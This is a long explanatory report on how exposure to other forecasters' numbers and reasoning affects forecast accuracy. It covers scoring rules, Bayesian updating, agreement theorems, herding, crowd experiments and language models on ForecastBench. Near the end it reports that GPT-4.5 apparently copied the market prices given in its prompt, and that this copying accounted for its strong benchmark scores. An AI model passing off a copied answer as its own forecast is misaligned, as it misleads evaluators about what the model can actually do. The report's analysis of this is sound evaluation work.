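# Does seeing rival forecasters' reasoning improve forecasts?

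## How the effect is measured, and how far a forecast should move

Judgemental forecasting means putting a probability on an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as whether a government will fall this year or whether a drug will pass its trial. The forecaster can be a person or a language model. Few forecasters work alone. Expert panels circulate their members' answers, tournaments let team-mates argue with one another, and developers have several language models read each other's output before any of them gives a final forecast. In each case there is exposure, which means that a forecaster sees other forecasters' numbers, their rationales (the written reasoning behind a forecast), or both before giving a final forecast.

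Reading other forecasters should help, since they know things that the reader does not. It might also do harm. A forecaster can stay too close to a number just because she has seen it, and forecasters who read one another can settle on a shared mistake.

Suppose a forecaster puts 75% on a central bank cutting its interest rate by June, then reads a rival's case for 40% and moves to 60%. If the bank cuts, her first forecast was closer, but that hardly proves she was wrong to revise it, since one outcome is compatible with almost any probability. To judge the revision, researchers need scores over many questions, an experiment with the right controls, and some account of how far the new evidence should have moved her.

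### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) gives the example that of 100 events at 0.6, roughly 60 should occur. His formal condition is that, over a chosen set of events, the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen.

Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on which set of forecasts is checked. Suppose she answers 100 questions, giving 90% to half of them and 10% to the other half. In the first half 35 events happen, and in the second 15. Her probabilities add up to 45 + 5 = 50, and 50 events happened, so she is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions. Yet the events she gave 90% happened only 70% of the time. Most forecasting research uses a stricter test, which checks each group of equal-probability forecasts separately,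 and "calibrated" has that stricter meaning in the rest of this report.

Even the stricter test is easy to pass. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two weather forecasters. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on half the days. The other says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but the first gives no indication of which days will be rainy. It lacks what statisticians call refinement, which is roughly how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't.

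Two common scores depend on both qualities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the bank cuts, the forecaster at 75% scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and her rival at 40% scores 0.36. If the bank doesn't cut, she scores 0.5625 and he scores 0.16. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

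Log loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. At 75%, her log loss is 0.29 if the bank cuts and 1.39 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. If she says 99.9% instead, her Brier score barely rises, to 0.998, but her log loss rises to 6.9.

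Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she averages 0.54 by reporting her beliefs and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Under such a rule, an experiment could find that exposure improved scores when it had only made forecasters report more confidently.

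In the example of the 100 questions, suppose the forecaster reads other people's forecasts, decides that she has been overconfident, and changes every 90% to 70% and every 10% to 30%. She is now perfectly calibrated and both her scores improve. But the questions are still in the same two piles, and she knows no more than before about which events will happen.

| Forecasts on the two halves | How often the events happened | Brier score | Log loss |
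|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% throughout | 50% overall | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The overconfident forecaster in the top row has the same Brier score as someone who knows nothing, and a worse log loss. Only the bottom row shows an improvement in telling which events are more likely. A study that reports only a lower Brier score could have found either that improvement or a reduction in overconfidence. Reducing overconfidence gives the smaller gain, from 0.25 to 0.21, and a general warning could produce it without any argument about a particular event.

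To measure how well a group does, researchers combine the individual forecasts, usually by taking their mean or median, and score the result as if it came from a single forecaster. That score can stay the same even when individual scores improve on average. If the forecasters at 75% and 40% both move to the midpoint, 57.5%, their average Brier score falls by 0.03 whether or not the bank cuts, but the score of their mean forecast doesn't change because the mean was already 57.5%.

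### The experiment and its controls

In the standard experiment, each forecaster first gives a probability alone. She then sees other people's forecasts, rationales or both, and gives a revised probability. Once the events have resolved, the experimenter scores both sets of forecasts.

Measuring the effect of exposure to rivals' reasoning requires a comparison group that makes a second attempt without exposure, after the same delay and with the same time to think. Forecasts can improve on a second attempt for other reasons. People who look at a question again may notice something they had missed, and if a week has gone by there will be news. A language model that gets a second attempt gets more computation. The effect of exposure is therefore the exposed group's gain minus the comparison group's gain.

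A rationale nearly always comes with a number, and the number is informative by itself. If a competent rival forecasts 40%, that is a reason to think again, whatever the argument. To measure the effect of the reasoning, an experimenter has to compare forecasters who saw numbers and rationales with forecasters who saw only the same numbers. Many studies leave out the numbers-only group, so they can't separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the numbers.

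The last comparison is with the plain average of the first forecasts, which requires no discussion. When forecasters merely drift together, as in the move to 57.5%, their individual scores improve, but anyone with the original numbers could have got the same improvement by averaging them. Deliberation here means any procedure in which forecasters read or discuss each other's reasoning and may then revise. If hours of deliberation leave the combined forecast no better than the plain average, they added little accuracy, though they may have had other benefits, such as a record of the arguments.

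A drawback of this design is that a forecaster who has written down 75% may defend it, and so end up closer to it than she would have if she had read the rival's case first. An experimenter can check for this by adding a group that reads the case before giving any number.

### How far the evidence justifies moving

Bayes' rule provides a benchmark for how far a forecaster should move, which none of these controls does. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 75% is 3 to 1 and 40% is 2 to 3. A forecaster starts with the prior odds, before any evidence particular to the case. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen as if it weren't. The product is her new odds.

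Whether agreement should make forecasters more confident depends on whether they are relying on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and each separately moves to 75%, or 3 to 1. Each must have evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the starting odds by 3 twice, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. If both forecasters relied on the same poll, the odds should be multiplied by 3 only once, so they should stay at 75%.

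The pair who disagree also start from 50%. The first forecaster's 75% means a ratio of 3, and her rival's 40% means a ratio of 2/3. If their evidence is independent, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The plain average of the two forecasts, 57.5%, is too low because the first forecaster has much stronger evidence. Her odds moved by a factor of 3, while her rival's moved by a factor of only 1.5 in the other direction.

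| Starting point | First forecasts | Evidence | Justified forecast | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% and 75% | the same | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% and 75% | independent | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% and 40% | independent | 67% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 75% and 40% | independent | 89% | 57.5% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster at 75% should raise her forecast after hearing from a rival at 40%. If such events happen only 20% of the time, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a rival who has moved from there to 40% has found evidence in favour of the event. No fixed rule about meeting in the middle could produce this result, so each forecaster needs to know where the other started.

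Multiplying the odds is right only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. In an example from Neyman, two experts forecast the next toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each expert sees one earlier toss come up heads, and so puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The right joint forecast is also 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4 if they saw different tosses. Multiplying the odds would give 4 to 1, or 80%, which is too high even for different tosses. The tosses are independent once the coin's bias is known, but each is evidence about the next toss only through that bias, so they partly repeat each other. Much of the evidence about real events probably has this structure. For example, two polls can both be accurate about public opinion today and still both be wrong about the vote.

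If the forecasters at 75% and 40% have exactly the same evidence and started from the same probability, at least one of them has misread the evidence, and multiplying makes no sense. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) summarises how philosophers divide over this case. Adam Elga would have each forecaster give the other's opinion equal weight, provided they are equally competent. Thomas Kelly objects that someone who already has the evidence behind a peer's judgement may be double-counting if she treats the judgement as further evidence. Both positions seem partly right. A competent rival's 40% is a sign that the reader may have made a mistake, though it adds no new fact about the central bank. The sensible response is to take some kind of average or, better still, to look for the mistake.

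Real cases usually fall between the extremes. Statisticians who combine many forecasts often "extremize", which means moving the average further from the starting point to make up for the evidence that averaging wastes. One rule that performed well on real data, in work that Neyman cites, moves the starting forecast by twice the forecasters' average update, measured in log-odds. If ten forecasters start at 50% and move to 75%, the rule gives 90%, which is the right answer for two forecasters with independent evidence. For ten with independent evidence, the right answer would be above 99.99%. That such a modest adjustment works well suggests that real forecasters share much of their evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also distinguishes between what everybody knew at the start, what each expert knows privately, and what all the experts know but the person combining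 their forecasts does not. The mix of these determines whether the combined forecast should move away from the starting point or back toward it.

The differences in score are small, which limits what any single experiment can establish. Suppose 67% is the right forecast for the rate cut. If the forecaster stays at 75%, her expected Brier score is about 0.007 worse than it would be at 67%. If she moves to the midpoint between her forecast and her rival's, it is 0.008 worse, so she would do slightly better to ignore the rival. The rival's expected score is 0.071 worse at 40%, so the rival has a strong reason to compromise. Distinguishing the 0.007 she would gain by moving to 67% from chance, at two standard errors, would take about 500 independent questions like this one. Studies with a few dozen questions can detect little except large effects.

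Forecasters can't tell from each other's numbers whether their evidence is shared or separate. Two people at 75% don't know whether to stay there or move to 90%, but they can decide if a rationale mentions the poll. The main argument for exchanging reasons is that they show how far the evidence overlaps, and so how far to move.

### What forecasters could learn from numbers alone

There is a serious argument that forecasters don't need to see each other's reasons. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Their view draws on a result from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability,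 each knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely.

A small example of Aumann's shows how one person can learn from another's unchanged forecast. There are four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. The true state is a. The first person can tell only whether the state is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d, so he gives the event a probability of 1/2. The second can tell only whether the state is d, so she gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number privately, and knowing it gives neither a reason to change. They then speak in turn. The second person says "1/3", which tells the first that the state isn't d. He repeats "1/2". Had the state been c, he would now have said 0, so she can rule out c as well, and she moves to 1/2.

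Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement after finitely many steps, provided each person can distinguish only finitely many situations. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat their conflicting numbers until the last round and then suddenly agree.

Forecasters can agree without having pooled what they know. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give a simple example in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. Two people each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 50%, so they agree from the start, although together they could have known the answer for certain. The authors also prove that if each piece of information is worth less to someone who already has the other, and this holds at every stage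 of the exchange, then people who nearly agree are also close to the forecast they would make with all their information combined.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regarded failures of this kind as rare. In their model, two people who exchange estimates once will, with probability 1, reach the answer that full disclosure would have given. This happens because different evidence almost always leads to slightly different probabilities, so an ideal reasoner who hears the exact number can work backwards to the evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with two people who each roll a slightly unfair die and estimate the chance that their rolls match. Someone who says 17.0% rather than 16.8% reveals their roll. But human forecasters don't mean anything by the difference between 16.8% and 17.0%, and no reader could decode it.

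The same review has an example closer to ordinary forecasting. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. It is tossed twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, picked independently at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both put 90% on the coin favouring heads. When Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin can infer that she saw heads, but there was an even chance that they saw the same toss. The probability that both see heads is 0.855 if the coin favours heads and 0.055 if it favours tails, so he should move to 94%. If Abigail had added "I saw the first toss", he would have stayed at 90% after seeing that same toss, or gone to 99% after seeing the second. The 94% is perfectly calibrated, but her reasons would add refinement by letting him separate the cases where he should be nearly sure from those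 where he shouldn't.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people forecasting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias. One has seen three heads and a tail and says 2/3, and the other has seen one head and three tails and says 1/3. But a person who had seen only a single head would also say 2/3. If that person pooled evidence with a rival who had reached 1/3 after three heads and seven tails, their joint forecast would be 38%, not the 50% that the symmetry of the two forecasts suggests. In Aumann's setting, they could reach 38% by repeatedly exchanging exact forecasts, but it would be quicker to tell each other how many tosses they had seen.

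In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a cruder account of how groups reach agreement. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and other people's, and the weights never change. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, works through a group of three. The first person weights everyone equally, the second splits her weight equally between herself and the first, and the third puts 3/4 on herself and 1/4 on the second. Their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0. After one round they are 1/3, 1/2 and 0, after two they are 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8, and eventually all three converge on 3/11. This final figure is a weighted average of the starting opinions, in which each person's influence depends on who listens to whom, regardless of who knows most.

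If the starting opinions are independent and unbiased estimates, and the group is large with nobody having much influence, DeGroot's consensus comes close to the truth. Otherwise, the model has two defects as a guide to how people should revise their opinions. An average always stays within the range of the opinions that went into it, so two people at 75% stay there even when their joint evidence justifies 90%. People who keep averaging also count the same opinion again each time it comes back to them through somebody else. The model may describe what people do more accurately than Aumann's theorem, since it requires so little of them.

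Real forecasters violate most of the assumptions behind the agreement theorems. They start from different base rates and round their forecasts. They don't know what evidence a rival could have had, so they can't infer that evidence from the rival's forecast. They also make mistakes in weighing evidence and suspect others of doing the same. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, and that they may be allowing for systematic errors in each other's reasoning. Sharing all the evidence does not always resolve disagreement either. Freeborn and colleagues describe models in which fully rational people with different background beliefs move further apart on a particular claim after seeing identical data.

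### Learning, anchoring and herding

The benchmark makes it easier to tell whether the forecaster at 75% has learned from her rival or anchored on a number. Assume again a 50% start and independent evidence, so that 67% is the justified forecast. If she moves to about 67% because of what the rival's evidence implies, she has learned. Anchoring means staying closer to a number one has seen or given than the evidence warrants. If she ends at 74%, she has anchored on her own first forecast, which is the usual result in studies of advice, and if she ends at 45%, she has anchored on her rival's.

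Herding occurs when forecasters in a group converge more than the information they exchanged justifies. Convergence alone does not show herding, since two ideal reasoners who told each other everything would both finish at 67%. If the pair instead both finish at 45%, or at 57.5% after seeing only each other's names and numbers, they may agree just as closely. Herding is a problem because the group's errors stop cancelling out.

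In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the answer, so people should not have moved their guesses towards it at all.

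A 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people a statistical model's predictions about whether students would pass a class. Where the model was wrong, they did worse than people who had no model to consult. The experimenters had told them that the model was 85% accurate, when in the second experiment its real accuracy was about 60%. Collins argues that following advice with that recommendation is reasonable and that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for it. He also points out that the same participants did much better than the unaided group where the model was right. The criticism seems sound, and it applies well beyond this study. Any use of advice, including a rival's forecast, will look like a bias if researchers look only at cases where the source was wrong.

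An observer can't diagnose anchoring from the sequence of numbers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of probabilities could have come from two rational people with suitable private information, so long as nobody contradicts a claim of absolute certainty. For example, two such people might both say 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. A forecaster who stays at 75% might be stubborn, or might have already allowed for everything the rival mentioned.

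Experimenters therefore need evidence from outside the conversation. In laboratory tasks with coins or urns, they control who sees what and can compute the justified revision exactly. They can't do this for real events, but they can vary the rationale a forecaster reads while holding the rival's number fixed. If she revises her forecast as much after reading an empty rationale as after reading one that contains a new and relevant fact, she is responding to the number. Experimenters can also wait for the outcomes and check whether the revised forecasts of people who saw a rival's reasoning are more accurate than those of people who simply forecast again without it.

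Another clue is whether a group's average forecast improves when it is extremized, meaning moved closer to 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that it generally does, but that the average of a team of superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, often needs little or no extremizing. The paper's interpretation is that their forecasts are already close to what someone with all of the team's information would say. The forecasts of a group that had merely herded would be just as close together, but if its members still held separate evidence they had never pooled, its average would not be extreme enough, and extremizing should still help.

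## What happens when forecasters see only each other's numbers

The simplest way to share forecasts is to show forecasters only each other's numbers. Prediction markets do this, since anyone can look up the price before trading. Seeing the numbers usually makes individual forecasters more accurate, but it can make their combined forecast worse, because people who adjust towards each other may stop contributing information that only they have.

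### Error and diversity

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their mean forecast is 0.7, and its squared error is only 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts:

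squared error of the mean = mean squared error − variance

Each forecaster's error is the error of the mean plus that forecaster's distance from the mean. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the products cancel out over the whole group, and the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance. The variance doesn't depend on the outcome, so if the event hadn't happened, the squared error of the mean would still have been 0.027 lower than the average squared error (0.49 compared with 0.517).

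Scott Page called this identity the "diversity prediction theorem" in a 2007 book, and people often cite it as a reason to keep forecasters apart. If diversity reduces the group's error, they argue, then anything that makes forecasters more alike must increase it. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that this doesn't follow, because individual error can change at the same time. The three forecasters could lose all their diversity in several ways:

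| Forecasts, for an event that happens | Mean squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| all move to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| all move to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| all move to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

If everyone moves to 0.7, this helps the individuals but not the group, as when the pair at 75% and 40% met at their midpoint. If everyone moves to 0.5, the group's error rises to 0.25. The combined forecast depends only on the mean, so a researcher who finds that exposure made forecasts more alike still has to check whether the mean moved towards the truth or away from it.

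### Information cascades

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model in which people who reason sensibly from each other's choices can all end up wrong. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately published another such model that year and called the process an informational cascade.

Suppose people take turns publicly predicting whether an event will happen, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. The first person follows her clue. The second gives the same answer if his clue agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he follows his own clue.

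If the first two people both say "yes", the third can infer that both had clues for "yes", which makes the odds 4 to 1. A contrary clue would only reduce them to 2 to 1, so she says "yes" whatever her clue. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in. Everyone after that also says "yes", so nobody learns what their clues were.

The first two people are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise their answers cancel out and the next pair starts over. A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, and adding more people doesn't help. If 100 people answered privately instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

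The cascade depends on people answering only "yes" or "no". If they stated probabilities, the third person would say 89% with a supporting clue and 67% with a contrary one, and everyone after her could tell which she had. Forecasters who publish probabilities should therefore be less vulnerable to cascades. Cascades can still happen, because some forecasters just copy the current median, and a reader can't tell a copied 80% from one reached independently.

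### Two experiments on estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in separate cubicles at ETH Zurich, in sessions of 12. Each student answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five answers to each. For two questions they learned nothing about each other's answers, for two they saw the average answer from the previous round, and for two they saw everyone's answers from all previous rounds. The experimenters paid for every answer within 40% of the truth, and most for those within 10%, so students earned nothing for conforming.

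Most of the first answers were too low, and a few were enormous. The average answer for the number of murders was 838, but the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the answers, which amounts to using the geometric mean. The geometric mean for the murder question was 174.

When students saw each other's answers, the answers became much more alike, but the error of the group's average fell only slightly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. The researchers scored its position from 6 (in the middle of the 12 answers) to 0 (outside all of them), and seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who did not.

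Exposure did not make the groups' average estimates less accurate, despite the paper's title. The identity implies that the individuals improved, since the spread fell and the group's error did not rise. A reanalysis by Farrell, which Becker cites, confirmed this. But exposure harmed anyone who relied on the spread of answers to judge how far to trust them. Twelve people who agree after reading each other's answers provide much weaker confirmation than twelve who agree independently, but they look the same to an outsider and feel more confident.

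The result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which giving people statistics or arguments as feedback had improved accuracy. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola thought the original experiment might have been too small to detect an improvement in the group's average, so they ran a larger one and published it in 2017.

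In one experiment, 1,360 people recruited online took part in groups of 40. They looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and could win money for accuracy. Each person gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. In 13 groups, everyone had the same number of network neighbours and saw those neighbours' average estimate before each revision. In another 13, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anybody else. Eight control groups also revised twice, but without seeing other people's estimates.

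In the networks where everyone had equal connections, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43% and average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10% and that of its median by 12%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so revising alone doesn't explain the gains. Becker estimates that an experiment designed like the earlier study would have missed such an improvement more than half the time.

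Groups did not reliably become more accurate when their network had a dominant member. If that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43%. If it pulled the group away from the truth, the error rose by 19%. The dominant member had this influence because everyone else repeatedly saw their estimate. Participants couldn't have been deferring to a leader, because they knew nothing about the shape of their network.

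The mean improved in the equal networks because the people with the worst first estimates revised them most. Averaging with one's neighbours should otherwise have left the mean unchanged. These people revised more partly because they were further from their neighbours, but the pattern remained, with a correlation of 0.25, after Becker allowed for that distance. People who hardly changed their estimates had more influence on the group's final estimate, and they tended to be more accurate.

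Seeing each other's numbers helps the group when the people who know least are the most willing to revise. Suppose the three forecasters at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are predicting an event that happens, and only the forecaster at 0.5 revises, moving halfway to the average of the other two. She ends at 0.65, the group's mean rises from 0.7 to 0.75, and its squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.063. If instead only the forecaster at 0.9 moves halfway to the average of the others, he ends at 0.75, the mean falls to 0.65, and the error rises to 0.123.

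People may have some idea of how well they can count sweets, but it is less clear that forecasters know which of their political or economic predictions are good. Becker acknowledges that the pattern may not extend beyond simple questions. When people exchanged financial forecasts in a further experiment, individual error fell by 25% on average and the group became no less accurate. The group result was weaker than in the experiment with the pictures, but the task was much closer to forecasting.

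### Earnings forecasts

Estimize.com is a website where users forecast companies' earnings. The site recorded what users viewed before they forecast, and those who viewed more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus (the combined forecast of all users) became less accurate.

People choose how much to look at, and those who look more may differ in other ways. Researchers therefore ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what users could see, for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast independently. In November 2015 Estimize switched to a "blind" platform.

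Sensible behaviour by individual forecasters can make the group's forecast worse even as it makes their own forecasts better. Suppose 100 people forecast a company's earnings, and their errors are independent and unbiased, with a mean squared error of 1. The average of all their forecasts then has an expected squared error of 0.01. Now suppose the first four people publish their forecasts and the other 96 see the average of those four. That average has an expected squared error of 0.25, so it is four times as reliable as any one person's own estimate. Each of the 96 does best by putting 80% of the weight on the published average and 20% on their own estimate.

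Each of the 96 improves a great deal, from an expected squared error of 1 to 0.2. But they have all absorbed the same errors from the first four people, and those errors don't cancel out, so the expected squared error of the 100-person average rises from 0.01 to about 0.16. This happens without anyone being irrational or conformist, because each person who correctly uses the available evidence to improve their own forecast also withholds most of what they could have added to the group's.

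### Why the results differ

The order in which people forecast probably explains much of the disagreement. In both laboratory experiments, everyone gave an estimate before seeing anyone else's, so the numbers they later saw reflected what the whole group knew. Before the switch, Estimize users could see others' forecasts before making their own. The earliest forecasters therefore had influence similar to that of the dominant member in Becker's networks, and later forecasts never fully reflected what the people making them privately knew.

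The first estimates matter too. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a 2022 paper, makes a similar case in its title. On the Swiss murder question, for example, a few enormous answers could pull a group's average far above what most of its members had guessed. Students who saw such an average had a reason to raise their answers. Most had guessed too low, so even a wildly wrong average could push them towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this is why the group's error fell slightly when students saw only the average. If the typical guess had been too high, the same skew would have pushed people further from the truth.

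The researchers also judged success differently. Lorenz and colleagues counted the loss of diversity and the rise in confidence as harms in themselves, while Becker and the Estimize researchers looked at whether the combined estimate was more accurate. The findings conflict less than the conclusions do, since exposure improved individual accuracy in all three studies.

An organiser can get most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by collecting a private forecast from everyone before showing anyone the others' forecasts. Forecasters can then learn from each other, and the organiser still has the plain average of the first forecasts if the revised ones turn out to be less accurate.

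### Language models that see a human forecast

Language models face the same problem when they see a human forecast, and early models did not solve it well. In Study 2 of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), models became more accurate after they saw the median human forecast, but their updated forecasts were less accurate than a plain average of that median and their initial forecasts.

Much more evidence has since come from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which language models forecast events that have not yet happened. Each round has 500 questions, half from regular data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the market questions, models in the "tournament" can see the market's forecast from about ten days before their own forecasts are due.

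In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, was beating several newer models on market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. It gave exactly the market forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the market's. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the market forecasts. They added that a model could have copied more effectively by looking up a newer price.

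The question became more important in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

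In tests of the hypothesis of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't show a statistically significant difference in accuracy, but they can't establish that accuracy is equal. The institute described the evidence as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation between different sets of questions. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

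Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also says that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or just repackaging market prices. But the correlation it cites as support is for GPT-4.5, which was not among the July leaders.

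The reply also describes a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its own rationales, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who put the chance of an interest rate cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better than the market. Moving from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by less than 0.007, and if the Fed had held rates, the 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score.

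### What the market price is worth

The following month, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what a forecaster on ForecastBench would score by submitting the price it was shown, unchanged. The benchmark reports a "Brier Index". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% scores 50 on this index and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculates the index by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying the result by 100.

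ForecastBench runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Nothing else changes, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the price.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
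| Copying the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the baseline models were barely more accurate than always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price improved their forecasts in 29 of 30 runs, but their departures from it made them less accurate, on average, than if they had repeated it. The models in the 2024 study similarly failed to make the best use of a good human forecast they were shown.

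The superforecasters had seen market prices too, and some mentioned them in their rationales. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Their lead over the copying score therefore measures their contribution better than their total score does. That lead was 4.67 points, compared with 5.67 for Cassi's system.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters separately and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The analysis describes the benchmark as the price forecasters were shown, but the scoring rule uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they saw. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both did significantly better than the newer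 price. Dominus considers it fair to report these uncorrected results because others had singled out both before the analysis began.

The figures in the table apply only to 11 August 2026, because the index changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points in four months even though they made no new forecasts.

Dominus rightly says that the analysis can't show which systems copied the market price. On half of the market questions the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so any competent forecaster would have ended up close to it. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and a system whose forecasts resemble the latest price may have looked it up or reached a similar view from the same news. The evidence that GPT-4.5 copied is stronger, because its prompt included the price and it so often gave exactly that number. If the 76.6 scored by Cassi's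 system is sound, the system can't have relied on copying alone, because even the newer price would have scored only 72.26.

Other tests have had mixed results on what models add to a market price. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models market data, news, both or neither for 100 events. The models forecast best with both and worst with neither. In a larger test on 1,367 events, the models always had both. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5 was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.042 against the market's 0.069.

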